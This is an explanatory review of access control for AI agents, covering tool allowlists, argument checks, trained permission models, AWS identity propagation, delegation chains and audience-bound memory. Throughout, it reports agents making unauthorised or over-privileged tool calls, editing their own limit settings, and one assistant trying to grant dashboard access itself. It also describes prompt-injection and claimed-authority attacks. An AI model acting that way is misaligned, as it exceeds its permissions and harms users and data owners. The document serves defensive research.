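A failure rate of zero measured in tests would give much less assurance than the proxy does. Suppose a model could see every tool and made no unauthorised choices in 200 independent trials. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p solves (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 similar requests would produce about 150 unauthorised choices. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, while the proxy's guarantee covers any wording if its assumptions hold and its code is correct.

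Tests of such a control should therefore look for both faults in the code and effects on useful work. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests these separately, first checking that the boundary behaves as specified and then using a benchmark to see how it changes what agents do.

Counting attempts at unauthorised or harmful actions also helps show whether a safeguard works. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an earlier safety test in which none of six hostile web pages caused harm, but the model never requested a harmful action, so the safeguard never had to act. Uppala does not report how many unauthorised calls reached the invocation check, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well that check works.

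Another limitation of the main runs was that they forced the model to call a tool, even when it would otherwise have refused or asked a question. Uppala therefore ran a second test in which the model could choose whether to call a tool, using 140 legitimate requests and 100 that the agent's authorised tools could not satisfy.

| Model | Legitimate requests completed: no rule / allowlist / tools removed | No tool called on impossible requests: allowlist / tools removed |
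|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% / 77.9% / 82.1% | 13% / 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% / 60.7% / 48.6% | 35% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% / 19.3% / 18.6% | 99% / 99% |

Removing tools improved Llama's performance on legitimate work and worsened Qwen's, although the proxy never refused an authorised call. Qwen may have done worse because the shorter list made it less likely to call any tool, which would also fit its jump from 35% to 86% on the impossible requests.

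The results for Claude Haiku suggest that forcing a choice exaggerated its disobedience. With the allowlist and free choice, it called no tool in 99 of the 100 impossible requests. The 11.5% came from a different set of requests, the 200 adversarial tasks, so this result cannot simply replace it. Llama still called a tool in 71% of the impossible requests after the proxy had removed the unauthorised tools. Those calls were permitted, but they could not have done what the user asked.

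### Tests on newer models

Two of the three models Uppala tested are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and the third dates from 2025. Tests of newer models give mixed results.

The most reassuring results come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks, each with one item that the rules did not allow the agent to complete and a forbidden tool that would complete it. In one task, an invoice had no contract, and the agent could see a tool for forcing it through that the instructions reserved for a manager. The agents never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. However, nobody in these tasks tried to talk the agent out of the rule, and most groups of runs were small. For a group of 84 runs, the calculation above gives an upper limit of 3.5% on the rate of forbidden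 tool use.

Hossain and Mahmud found that written rules were less reliable when requests were worded differently from the rules. Their agent had a tool for editing its own settings, and six of them controlled its limits, such as who could contact it and where it could write files. In one request, a user asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the agent to the whole local network in five of six trials, although the user had not mentioned that setting.

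The researchers then tried two written prohibitions. One named the six settings, and the other described the effects the agent must not cause.

| Protection | Protected settings changed when the user named the change | Changed when the user described only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Rule naming the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Rule describing the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
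| Check in the tool's code | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each rule stopped the requests that shared its vocabulary and had no effect on the others. With both rules together, four changes still got through in 36 requests. Across all runs of the code check on this model and a small Llama model, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and none succeeded. The researchers treat the number of attempts as the measurement, because the code guarantees that none succeed. A short pilot with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern. The study used only six wordings of each type, so its exact rates may not carry over to other requests.

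Other tests suggest that a model can resist attackers and still exceed its permissions. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), three models never attempted the attacker's goal in 209 test cases with injected instructions. But when the system ran their calls without a check, they made 57 changes to data that went beyond what the task required. In *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that serve several people at once, four agents made unauthorised tool calls in 21.8 to 71.8% of episodes. Many of those episodes still ended with the right outcome, so checking only outcomes would have missed the unauthorised calls in them.

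### Permitted tools used harmfully

The check Hossain and Mahmud tested let the agent call the settings tool but refused certain arguments, the values the model supplies with a call. Uppala's proxy has no rules about arguments, so if a support agent may issue refunds, the proxy will pass on a refund of any amount to any account.

In the test of MCP systems, hiding unneeded tools would have prevented few of the 241 attempts to change data that the controls refused. Only 15 used a tool that the reference solution did not need, while 219 differed from that solution in their arguments or in the state of the data.

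An agent with several tools may also choose one more powerful than the job requires. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues gave eight models 544 tasks, such as changing an employee's manager. For that task, three tools used the normal personnel system and three more powerful ones bypassed its safeguards, for example by writing directly to the database. Each normal tool failed on its first call and worked on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a more powerful tool before trying all the normal ones in 1.5% of tasks, GPT-5.2 in 5.7% and Qwen3-30B in 63.4%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another test, which found substantial over-privilege among ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

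Telling the models to prefer the least privilege and labelling each tool's power reduced the rate to 6.8% for Qwen3-30B and zero for GPT-5.2. But the low rates partly reflect models delaying their use of powerful tools or giving up on tasks. Qwen3-30B still used a powerful tool at some point in 67.5% of tasks. Without the extra guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each normal tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the labels alongside enforcement. Where a task never needs the powerful tools, removing them from the list would be more reliable.

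In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none runs a fixed, fail-closed check on the arguments before the call, although developers can add one. Stripe's toolkit also relies on restricted keys, which limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform but do not check individual payments. The audit did not cover checks that Stripe may run on its own servers.

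In a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The account number was in the right format, so the call went through to a simulated payment system. A control called ScopeGate blocked the same call because the number was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also blocks payments above a ceiling and any call that causes an error in the check itself. An early version failed open when the amount was "not a number", a special value that passed the ceiling check because it never counts as greater than anything. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model. Mellafe Zuvic built both the control and the tests, so independent attackers might find more faults.

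*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general language for argument rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules let the agent read the 20 most recent emails and send Slack messages only to that account. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and prompts the agent to continue with the original task.

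Because nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gets more information, such as the user's Slack name. An email containing injected instructions might then cause the model to loosen the rules. To prevent this, Progent compares A(P), the set of calls that the current policy P allows, with A(P′), the set that the proposed policy P′ would allow. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing new and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person has to approve it. A logic solver makes the comparison instead of a language model, so injected instructions can't manipulate it.

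With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Another defence tested on AgentDojo asked a model which tools the task needed and removed the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent and interfered more with useful work, because it could only allow or block a tool entirely.

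The main tests automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how good the model-written rules were, not the effect of requiring approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, which suggests that review need not take much work.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output. The disagreement with Progent is partly about whom the rules are meant to stop. Progent assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker's text arrives through emails or web pages. In Uppala's claimed-authority tasks, the user asks for something forbidden, and rules drafted from that request might allow it. Progent also accepts fixed rules that override the drafted ones, and a company would need these to restrict its own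 staff. Neither approach prevents harm within the permitted values, such as when an attacker uses a web page to persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two levels by filtering the tool list for each request and then checking the content and effect of each call. It also distinguishes permission to draft an action from permission to carry it out.

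These controls also block some legitimate work. In the test of MCP systems, agents completed 68 of 69 ordinary sessions without a check and 60 of 68 with an access list.

### Training models to apply permissions

Some researchers want the model itself to learn who may know or do what. Their best argument is that filters handle two common situations badly. A filter cannot withhold knowledge already in the model's weights, and it works poorly when one document contains both permitted and forbidden facts. For example, an accountant may need the charges in a medical record but have no right to see the diagnosis, so removing the whole record would stop legitimate work. Software can remove the forbidden fields from a well-structured record, but removing forbidden facts is much harder when they are mixed with permitted ones in prose.

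*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both situations and also tool calls. The application puts the user's permissions in the standing instructions and labels each document and tool. The researchers train the model to write the permission the request needs, the permissions the user has, and a decision before it answers. The training examples include users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none.

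The experiment used three models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. For authorised users, the trained models chose the right phone action in 94.5 to 96.1% of cases, about the same as models with ordinary training for the task. They refused nearly all unauthorised requests. Their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

The hardest test used questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, which draw on knowledge stored in the models' weights. Attackers tried techniques such as false claims of authority and automatically refined prompts. For users with the wrong permissions, attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time on any model. For users with no permissions, the two larger models did equally well, but the smallest failed in 6.5% of cases without an attack and in 9.1% under the most effective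 attack.

Li and colleagues also altered the model's written reasoning. When they inserted a false statement that the permissions did not match, refusals of authorised requests rose from 0 to 100%. This shows that the answer depends on the written decision. The interventions they describe do not test what would happen if an attacker inserted a false approval.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. They found that stating a user's permissions shifts these numbers mainly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. For a hidden state h, PERMIT calculates its position along the important directions, z = Rh, where R is a learned matrix. It then replaces h with

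h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z)

Here z̃ is a new position learned for the user's permission level, and α sets the strength of the change.

The researchers tested this on medical-system records with four staff roles, each with four permission levels. The forbidden facts were in the context, and the score was the share of answers that revealed any of them.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 97.0% |
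| Permission rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

PERMIT still gave authorised users nearly as much correct information as the uncontrolled Llama model, and slightly more than the uncontrolled Qwen model. When users claimed to be administrators or told the model to ignore its rules, PERMIT's leakage on Llama rose to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% under the written rules.

These are strong results, and PERMIT can separate permitted from forbidden facts within a record, which a filter on whole documents cannot do. But unlike Uppala's zero, PERMIT's is a measurement, and it applies to one model and one set of questions. The same method leaked on the other model. The strength α also has to be tuned, since a weak setting leaks and a strong one suppresses permitted facts. Changing the model would require new measurements, whereas the proxy's rules stay the same for any model.

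Both methods also depend on the application to supply the user's true permissions, so they still need an authority check outside the model. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control. A company could filter out whole documents first, then use PERMIT on the mixed records that remain. Knowledge in the model's weights can't be filtered this way first, so a company that relied on Chain-of-Authorization to protect it would have to accept whatever failure rate it measured.

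## Amazon's design for passing a user's authority through an agent

An authority check needs the user's identity, which can easily be lost when a request passes through an agent. For example, an employee may sign in to a chat page that calls an agent, which then calls a database. If the agent connects under its own account, the database receives the agent's name, not the employee's.

In August 2026, three AWS staff published a design that carries an employee's identity through an agent to the data. *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a company whose Sales and Finance departments share one agent for customer records. Sales staff may read contracts, pricing and the sales pipeline, and Finance staff may read invoices, payments and financial reports. The company keeps these records in a database, a document store and Salesforce,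 an outside service for managing customers.

### The confused deputy

The easy way to build such an agent is to give it a service account (a login that belongs to a program) with access to everything, and have the agent's code add a filter to each query. AWS calls this a single point of failure. If the filter fails, the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

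The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described it in 1988, about eleven years after it happened. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. According to a University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, but customers did not. When a customer named the billing file for the output, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

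The access check worked correctly, but it tested the compiler's rights even though the customer had chosen the file. The episode convinced Hardy that systems needed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

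Meta had a failure of this kind in 2026 with an AI support tool that could reset Instagram passwords. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that code behind the tool did not check whether the email address a person supplied was the one registered to the account. The tool therefore sent reset links to people who did not own the accounts. The hijackings began around 17 April and went on for about six weeks. Meta notified 20,225 people. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the number of victims may be lower because some of those people may have reset their own passwords.

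The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats the incident as both a confused deputy and a prompt injection. Meta's explanation suggests a simpler fault, that ordinary code didn't compare the requested address with the one on file. A more cautious model might have refused some of the requests, but that comparison would have stopped every link to an unregistered address. Amazon's design would not have helped directly, because it starts with a sign-in, and people recovering an account can't sign in. Their authority has to come from something already tied to the account, such as a confirmation sent to the address on file.

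### One request through the design

Suppose the sales employee asks the shared agent for Harlow Freight's contract. She signs in through Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, and a small function copies her department from her user record into her tokens. A token here is a signed set of facts about her, called claims, that other services can verify. If anyone changed "Sales" to "Finance" in the token, the signature would no longer match.

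The service that hosts the agent then checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and department claim. If any of them is wrong, it rejects the request before the agent's code runs. In the example, the accepted departments include both Sales and Finance, so this check would stop an engineer but would not separate Sales users from Finance users, which happens at the three data sources.

The agent's own account has no access to the database. To get access, the agent must present the employee's token to AWS's credential service, which verifies the token again and returns database credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the tag "Sales". An access rule compares that tag with the department name in each record's key. If the agent requests a Finance record, AWS refuses the request, so the agent never receives forbidden records that it would have to filter out. According to AWS, a setup mistake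 that drops the tag also leads to refusal, so this part of the design fails closed.

The document store has weaker protection. Each document has a department label, and the agent's code adds the filter "Department equals Sales" to the search. This is pre-filtering, but the agent's account can search every document, and AWS's access rules cannot inspect the filter. AWS acknowledges this and recommends a separate document store for each department if a company needs stricter isolation. Prompt injection alone should not remove the filter, because the code takes the department from the token, not the model. A programming error or an attacker who gained control of the agent's code could remove it.

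AWS's access rules do not apply inside Salesforce, so AWS's identity service exchanges the employee's token for one that Salesforce issues to her. Salesforce identifies her by a permanent ID in the signed token and applies its own sharing rules to the agent's query, which contains no department filter.

| Data source | What enforces the limit | Result if the agent's code requests Finance data for a Sales employee |
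|---|---|---|
| Database | AWS access rule on her temporary credentials | Refused |
| Document store | Filter that the agent's code adds | Returned |
| Salesforce | Salesforce's sharing rules for her account | Withheld |

The post provides configuration and sample code but no test results. The protection depends on how current and specific the department claim is. Cognito adds the claim at sign-in, so an employee who moves from Sales to Finance keeps her old access until her tokens expire. A department is also a broad category, so all Sales employees can read every Sales record in the database, including those of customers they no longer work with. Companies can use a region, role or project as the claim instead.

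AWS also states that even a compromised agent cannot reach unauthorised data. For the database, that claim assumes the agent cannot keep a Finance employee's token and use it later in a Sales employee's session.

In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that large companies run agents on several clouds and applications, and she doubts that the industry has worked out how to govern them together. She adds that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need an independent way to test the controls.

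### Delegating a task

The exchange with Salesforce uses a standard called OAuth Token Exchange. OAuth lets an application act on a person's data without learning her password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up with one of two bad arrangements. Either the agent reuses the employee's token, so the logs can't distinguish her actions from the agent's, or it holds a broad, permanent key. With Token Exchange, the agent presents its own credential and her token, and receives a new token that names her in one field and the agent in another. The receiving service can then apply her rights and still record that an agent made the call.

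A company can use the standard without getting that record. AWS's Salesforce example sets the agent's token to "none", so the exchange identifies the employee and the registered application but not the particular agent. In AWS's similar design for SAP's business software, SAP records each action under the employee's identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a later AWS preview that gives separate identities to agents sharing one access role, so that they can be distinguished in logs and rules. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS will also give sub-agents their own identities.

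A system that knows who is acting must still determine what they may do. An OAuth permission can let an agent call a "transfer" function, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that it cannot limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists other limits that such permissions omit, including the purpose, the allowed recipients, the relevant documents and expiry when the task is complete. A spending cap is also insufficient. If a user with a $500 cap asks an agent to pay $100, the cap would still allow a payment of $499, which the user did not authorize.

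A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a request name one action on one resource, with exact values. But each call needs its own authorisation, so the user may have to confirm every step. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that works out the expected calls from the user's request. Tallam reports that PAuth completed all harmless tasks in its tests and gave a warning for every injected attack.

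For actions that do need confirmation, the agent must not be able to supply it. Vivek Vuppala, a product manager, gives an example of why in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to.

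Vuppala's remedy is to show the employee exactly what the agent will submit. Once she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, filing one request for viewing access. That authority works once and expires if unused. A different dashboard requires a new confirmation. After a manager approves the request, a separate service grants the access. It reads the details from the stored record, never from the agent, and rechecks that the employee is eligible.

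If the agent can click the "approve" button, a confirmation doesn't prove that the user approved the action. For higher-risk actions, Vuppala recommends requiring something only a person can provide, such as a tap on a passkey or a face scan. *AI Identity* describes a standard method, CIBA, in which the sign-in service sends the approval request directly to a device the user has already registered.

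Expiry matters because companies often forget their agents. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had working access, and 19% used keys that never expired. The 76% includes some agents that are still in use, because some run only once a quarter.

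### Combining the limits

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer, according to Observer. Put more exactly, the agent's effective authority E should be the intersection of the user's rights U, the agent's own rights A and the needs of the task T:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the sales employee asks the agent to write a renewal offer for Harlow Freight that takes late payments into account, and to email it to the customer.

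| Action | User may (U) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Harlow contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Read Harlow's invoices | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Email the customer | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read other customers' contracts | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Each refusal depends on a different limit. Without U, the agent would read Finance's invoices for someone who has no right to them, the confused deputy problem again. Without A, an agent approved only for drafting could write to customers. Without T, text injected into one contract could make the agent read all the others. The agent can still draft an offer from the contract, and the employee can send it herself.

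Amazon's database example covers U and part of A, since the temporary credentials are read-only. It has no equivalent of T, so a question about Harlow gives the agent access to all Sales records for 15 minutes. T is the hardest limit to enforce because the task arrives as a sentence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes turning that sentence into an enforceable permission as the unresolved problem.

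An agent's own limits matter more when it works without a user. AWS has a separate agent for accounting exceptions, such as payments that do not match an invoice. Help Net Security's *AWS gives its ERP agent deny-by-default rules and a separate identity* (2026) explains that the agent uses its own account when working alone and switches to a person's identity when someone steps in. A company could let the agent read any purchase order but post accounting entries only below $50,000.

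The intersection covers each action separately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits both reading documents and sending email. The token does not prevent an agent from reading a confidential document and then emailing it outside the company.

### Roles, relationships and purposes

*Privacy Conductor* checks a requester's relationship to the subject of a document as well as the requester's role. In a clinic, a doctor must be assigned to a patient to open that patient's chart, because a rule based only on roles would open every chart to every doctor. The gate compares the requester's role, the setting in which that role applies and the requester's assignments with the permitted roles, sensitivity level and subject on the document's label. Medical, financial and employment records require an assignment, while public and internal documents do not. The gate refuses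 anything that fails a check.

The researchers created 105 synthetic documents and 24 users and tested all 2,520 pairings. The gate permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy specified. The relationship rule blocked 367 pairings in which the user had a permitted role but no assignment. A rule based only on roles would have allowed those too, for a total of 626.

The design draws on contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on its sender, recipient, subject, content and the terms under which it is shared. The gate checks those terms only through roles and relationships. It refuses a doctor acting in an administrative capacity, but it cannot stop an assigned doctor from opening a chart out of curiosity. Checking purpose would require evidence from outside the conversation, such as a scheduled appointment, because a user can type a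 false reason into a prompt.

*Privacy Conductor* also tests whether models can write the labels. Six models, in seven configurations, identified the sensitivity level correctly for 78 to 86% of documents but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80%. With their labels, the gate released 9 to 64 pairings that the original policy refused, and it blocked 26 to 100 that the policy allowed.

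A single annotator wrote the original labels, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements. The models were also inconsistent. When they labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, and majority voting did not reliably help. The paper's explanation is that a document's text shows what it contains but not whom the organisation has decided to trust with it. The researchers suggest that models could draft the descriptive parts of a label and an accountable person could approve the list of roles, but they have not tested this.

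### Questions with no single document behind them

Whole-document labels also do not cover answers that a database calculates. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" The agent must write a database query to answer this, and no document contains the resulting number.

Ahmed divides the authority check into three scopes. Entity scope determines whether the user may see anything about Acme. Data scope determines whether the user's role may use order records, and field scope determines which columns the system must hide. If several customers have similar names, the system has to apply the user's permissions before it asks which one the user means, because the list of choices could reveal a confidential customer.

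A user may be allowed to see only some of the data needed to answer a question. For example, the sales employee might ask which customers have both overdue invoices and unresolved support cases when she is allowed to see only the support cases. If the agent leaves out the invoices without telling her, she gets a plausible but misleading list. Ahmed recommends refusing, returning the permitted part with an explanation, or asking her to narrow the question. However, an explanation such as "I could not retrieve the ticketing data" reveals that such data exist. The answer can instead state which records it covers without listing those it leaves out.

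Ahmed compared an agent that turned questions directly into queries with one that ran these checks first. Over 21 questions on synthetic data, the direct agent broke the access policy seven times and gave eight confidently wrong answers, while the checked agent did neither. When both answered, they were right equally often. The direct agent's violations are unsurprising because it had no permission check. Both agents also received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so the study does not show what happens when a model mistakes one customer for another and the system checks permission for the wrong one.

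### Chains of agents

One agent often passes part of a task to another, and the user's identity can get lost. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with an employee's assistant that can search only a public directory and a specialist agent that can read full personnel, finance or security records. The employee, whose rights cover only the public fields, makes an ordinary planning request that does not mention private data. The assistant has to ask the specialist and pass back its reply. The researchers vary whether the employee's identity and permissions travel with the request.

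If they do not, the specialist is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Its own access is valid, but it has no information about whom the record is for. Reviewing the assistant's permissions would not reveal the problem either because, as Help Net Security notes, an agent can receive output that another agent produced with different permissions, even though no permissions pass between them.

The intersection rule extends to chains. Let G₀ be the user's rights. At each handover k, the delegated authority shrinks to what the subtask needs:

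Gₖ = Gₖ₋₁ ∩ Tₖ

The agent that receives the subtask may then use only the rights in Gₖ ∩ Aₖ, where Aₖ is the agent's own set of rights. In the *EAIR* example, G₀ contains only the public fields, so the specialist may return only those fields, even if it can read others.

Token Exchange can record who acted for whom along the chain, but according to *Bounded Agents* it does not narrow the authority at each step. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two kinds of token that can, Macaroons and Biscuit. Any holder can add restrictions to them, but nobody can remove those restrictions. Tallam cites a system for agents that uses Biscuit tokens for longer chains. It verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) instead evaluates each request against a current map of who has delegated what to whom. It can also attach conditions,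 such as allowing access only to records from the EU.

A long chain of agents may still be running when someone withdraws the user's permission. A check at the start misses the change, and a check before delivery catches it only after the agents have done the work. Tallam favours checking at each access, and argues that short expiry times are a poor substitute because agents work so fast. If nothing else cancels a 15-minute credential, an agent that makes ten requests a second could make 9,000 after the user loses her rights. A credential limited to 50 requests would allow at most 50, however fast the agent works.

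A chain of agents may also be permitted to give only part of an answer. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can read the main deal files but not a restricted memo about a possible liability. The agent is right to leave the memo out, but the agent that writes the summary must not present the summary as complete.

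Tallam found three related faults in a business AI platform, none involving an attacker. When a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace, it let the user continue with wider access. An entry service reported success when the same step failed. The platform also checked the credentials of add-on agents, but not whether their software came from an approved build. The developers fixed the first two faults by refusing entry whenever the step failed. The faults show that ordinary error handling can widen a user's authority, though three cases on one platform can't establish how common such problems are.

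### Inference from permitted data

Even with perfect permissions, people can work out forbidden facts from permitted ones. Suppose a manager may see a team's average pay but no individual salaries. The team's six members earn an average of $50,000. One leaves, and the average for the other five, whose pay has not changed, is $48,000. The manager can then calculate that the person who left earned 6 × $50,000 − 5 × $48,000 = $60,000. Both averages were permitted, and no check on a single record would have detected a problem.

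The problem is older than language models, and the manager could do this sum without an agent. One could therefore blame the company's rules rather than the agent, but that is less convincing when an agent can search and combine thousands of documents that no employee would have time to read. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into individually harmless subtasks that together break security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. In another study, agents used ordinary web searches to link anonymised interviews to named people.

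Limiting the agent to what the task needs reduces the risk by leaving it less material to combine. A company can also forbid particular combinations of sources and enforce those rules with software that tracks which data contributed to each result. Tallam reports that one system of this kind, PCAS, raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%. That figure covers only written rules, and a company that had not anticipated the salary calculation would have no rule against it. Recording the sources behind each answer at least lets investigators trace a disclosure afterwards. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

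## Assistants with memory: limiting recall to what everyone present may see

An assistant that remembers past conversations can leak a secret without opening a file. Suppose a manager has a personal agent that answers her messages in private and group chats. Alice tells the agent privately that she is applying for a job elsewhere, and the agent stores this. A week later, Bob asks the agent in his own chat whether Alice could lead a project in the spring. Alice's job search is relevant to the question, so a search of the agent's memory may well find it, and the LLM application will then put it in the context for the reply to Bob.

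Document permissions don't cover remarks made in a chat, because a remark has no list of authorised readers. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternative of giving the model everything and relying on it to withhold private details. In its synthetic workplace chats, a model spoke for one employee and had notes about that person's private life. The instructions named the people who should not learn the private details. GPT-5.5 still revealed some in 14.2% of replies to a single colleague and 26.7% of replies to a group. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups.

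### An audience for every memory

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a September 2026 paper by Sibo Liu, moves the decision out of the model. The application labels each stored item with its audience, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. Let V be the set of people present at one turn of a later conversation. An item m may enter the context only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

In other words, everyone present must already belong to the item's audience. The owner belongs to every audience, and a public item's audience is everyone. The paper works through three items and three turns:

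| Stored item | Group turn: owner, Alice, Bob | Private turn: owner, Bob | Turn with unidentified participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said in the group of owner, Alice and Bob | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Said by Alice in private | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Public | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

Bob was in the group, so the agent can use the group's remark in his private chat. It couldn't do so if each conversation had its own separate memory. Alice's private remark stays out of both turns because Bob never heard it. When the application can't identify the participants, it fails closed by setting V to everyone, which leaves only public items.

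The rule ignores what an item means, so it is stricter than a discreet person would be. If Alice and Bob each tell the agent privately that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the agent has two items and can use neither in the group. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, accepts this overblocking because recognising that both people know the same fact would require interpreting content, and a mistake could cause a leak. Similarly, once Carol joins the group, the agent can't use what it stored there before she came, even if the chat service lets her read the earlier messages.

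At the other extreme, when only the owner is present, the assistant can recall everything, including any text that a hostile contact planted in an earlier conversation. That text may then be in the same context as her secrets. The rule keeps planted text from reaching people outside its original audience, but it doesn't stop the model from obeying that text.

### Keeping the labels correct

The application identifies who is present from the email addresses, account names or phone numbers that the messaging service supplies. Code called an identity resolver matches each of these to one person, so Bob counts as the same participant on email and on Slack. If the application can't establish who was present when someone said something, it doesn't store the remark. A wrong match is more dangerous than a missing one, because if the resolver matches Bob's address to Alice, the rule will give Bob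 access to Alice's memories.

Agents also store material derived from several items, such as a summary of a month's conversations. The application writes a separate summary for each audience where the sources can stay separate. If it needs a single summary, only people who may see every source may see that summary. For example, only the owner and Alice may see a summary of the group chat and Alice's private chat. If the summary also draws on a private chat with Carol, only the owner may see it.

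The model may write the summary, but code records which items went into it and works out who may see it. This division is sensible because models reproduced lists of permitted roles poorly in the *Privacy Conductor* tests. If the record of sources is incomplete, the application discards or quarantines the summary. In eight matched cases, the derived item always remained available with the intersection method, but never when all mixed items were suppressed. The search ranked the derived item first in only four of the eight.

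An audience never grows by itself. To share an item more widely, someone with authority has to approve it for one exact set of people, which the paper calls a grant. Suppose the owner decides that Bob should know about Alice's job search and approves the item for {owner, Bob}. The agent may now use it in Bob's private chat but still not in the group, because neither {owner, Alice} nor {owner, Bob} contains all three people. With grants, the application admits m at time t if m is current and

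V ⊆ A for some A in {Aud(m)} ∪ Grants(m, t)

An item is current if its record of sources is complete and nobody has revoked, replaced or quarantined it or anything it came from. Summaries don't inherit grants, since a summary could still exist after the permission that justified it has ended.

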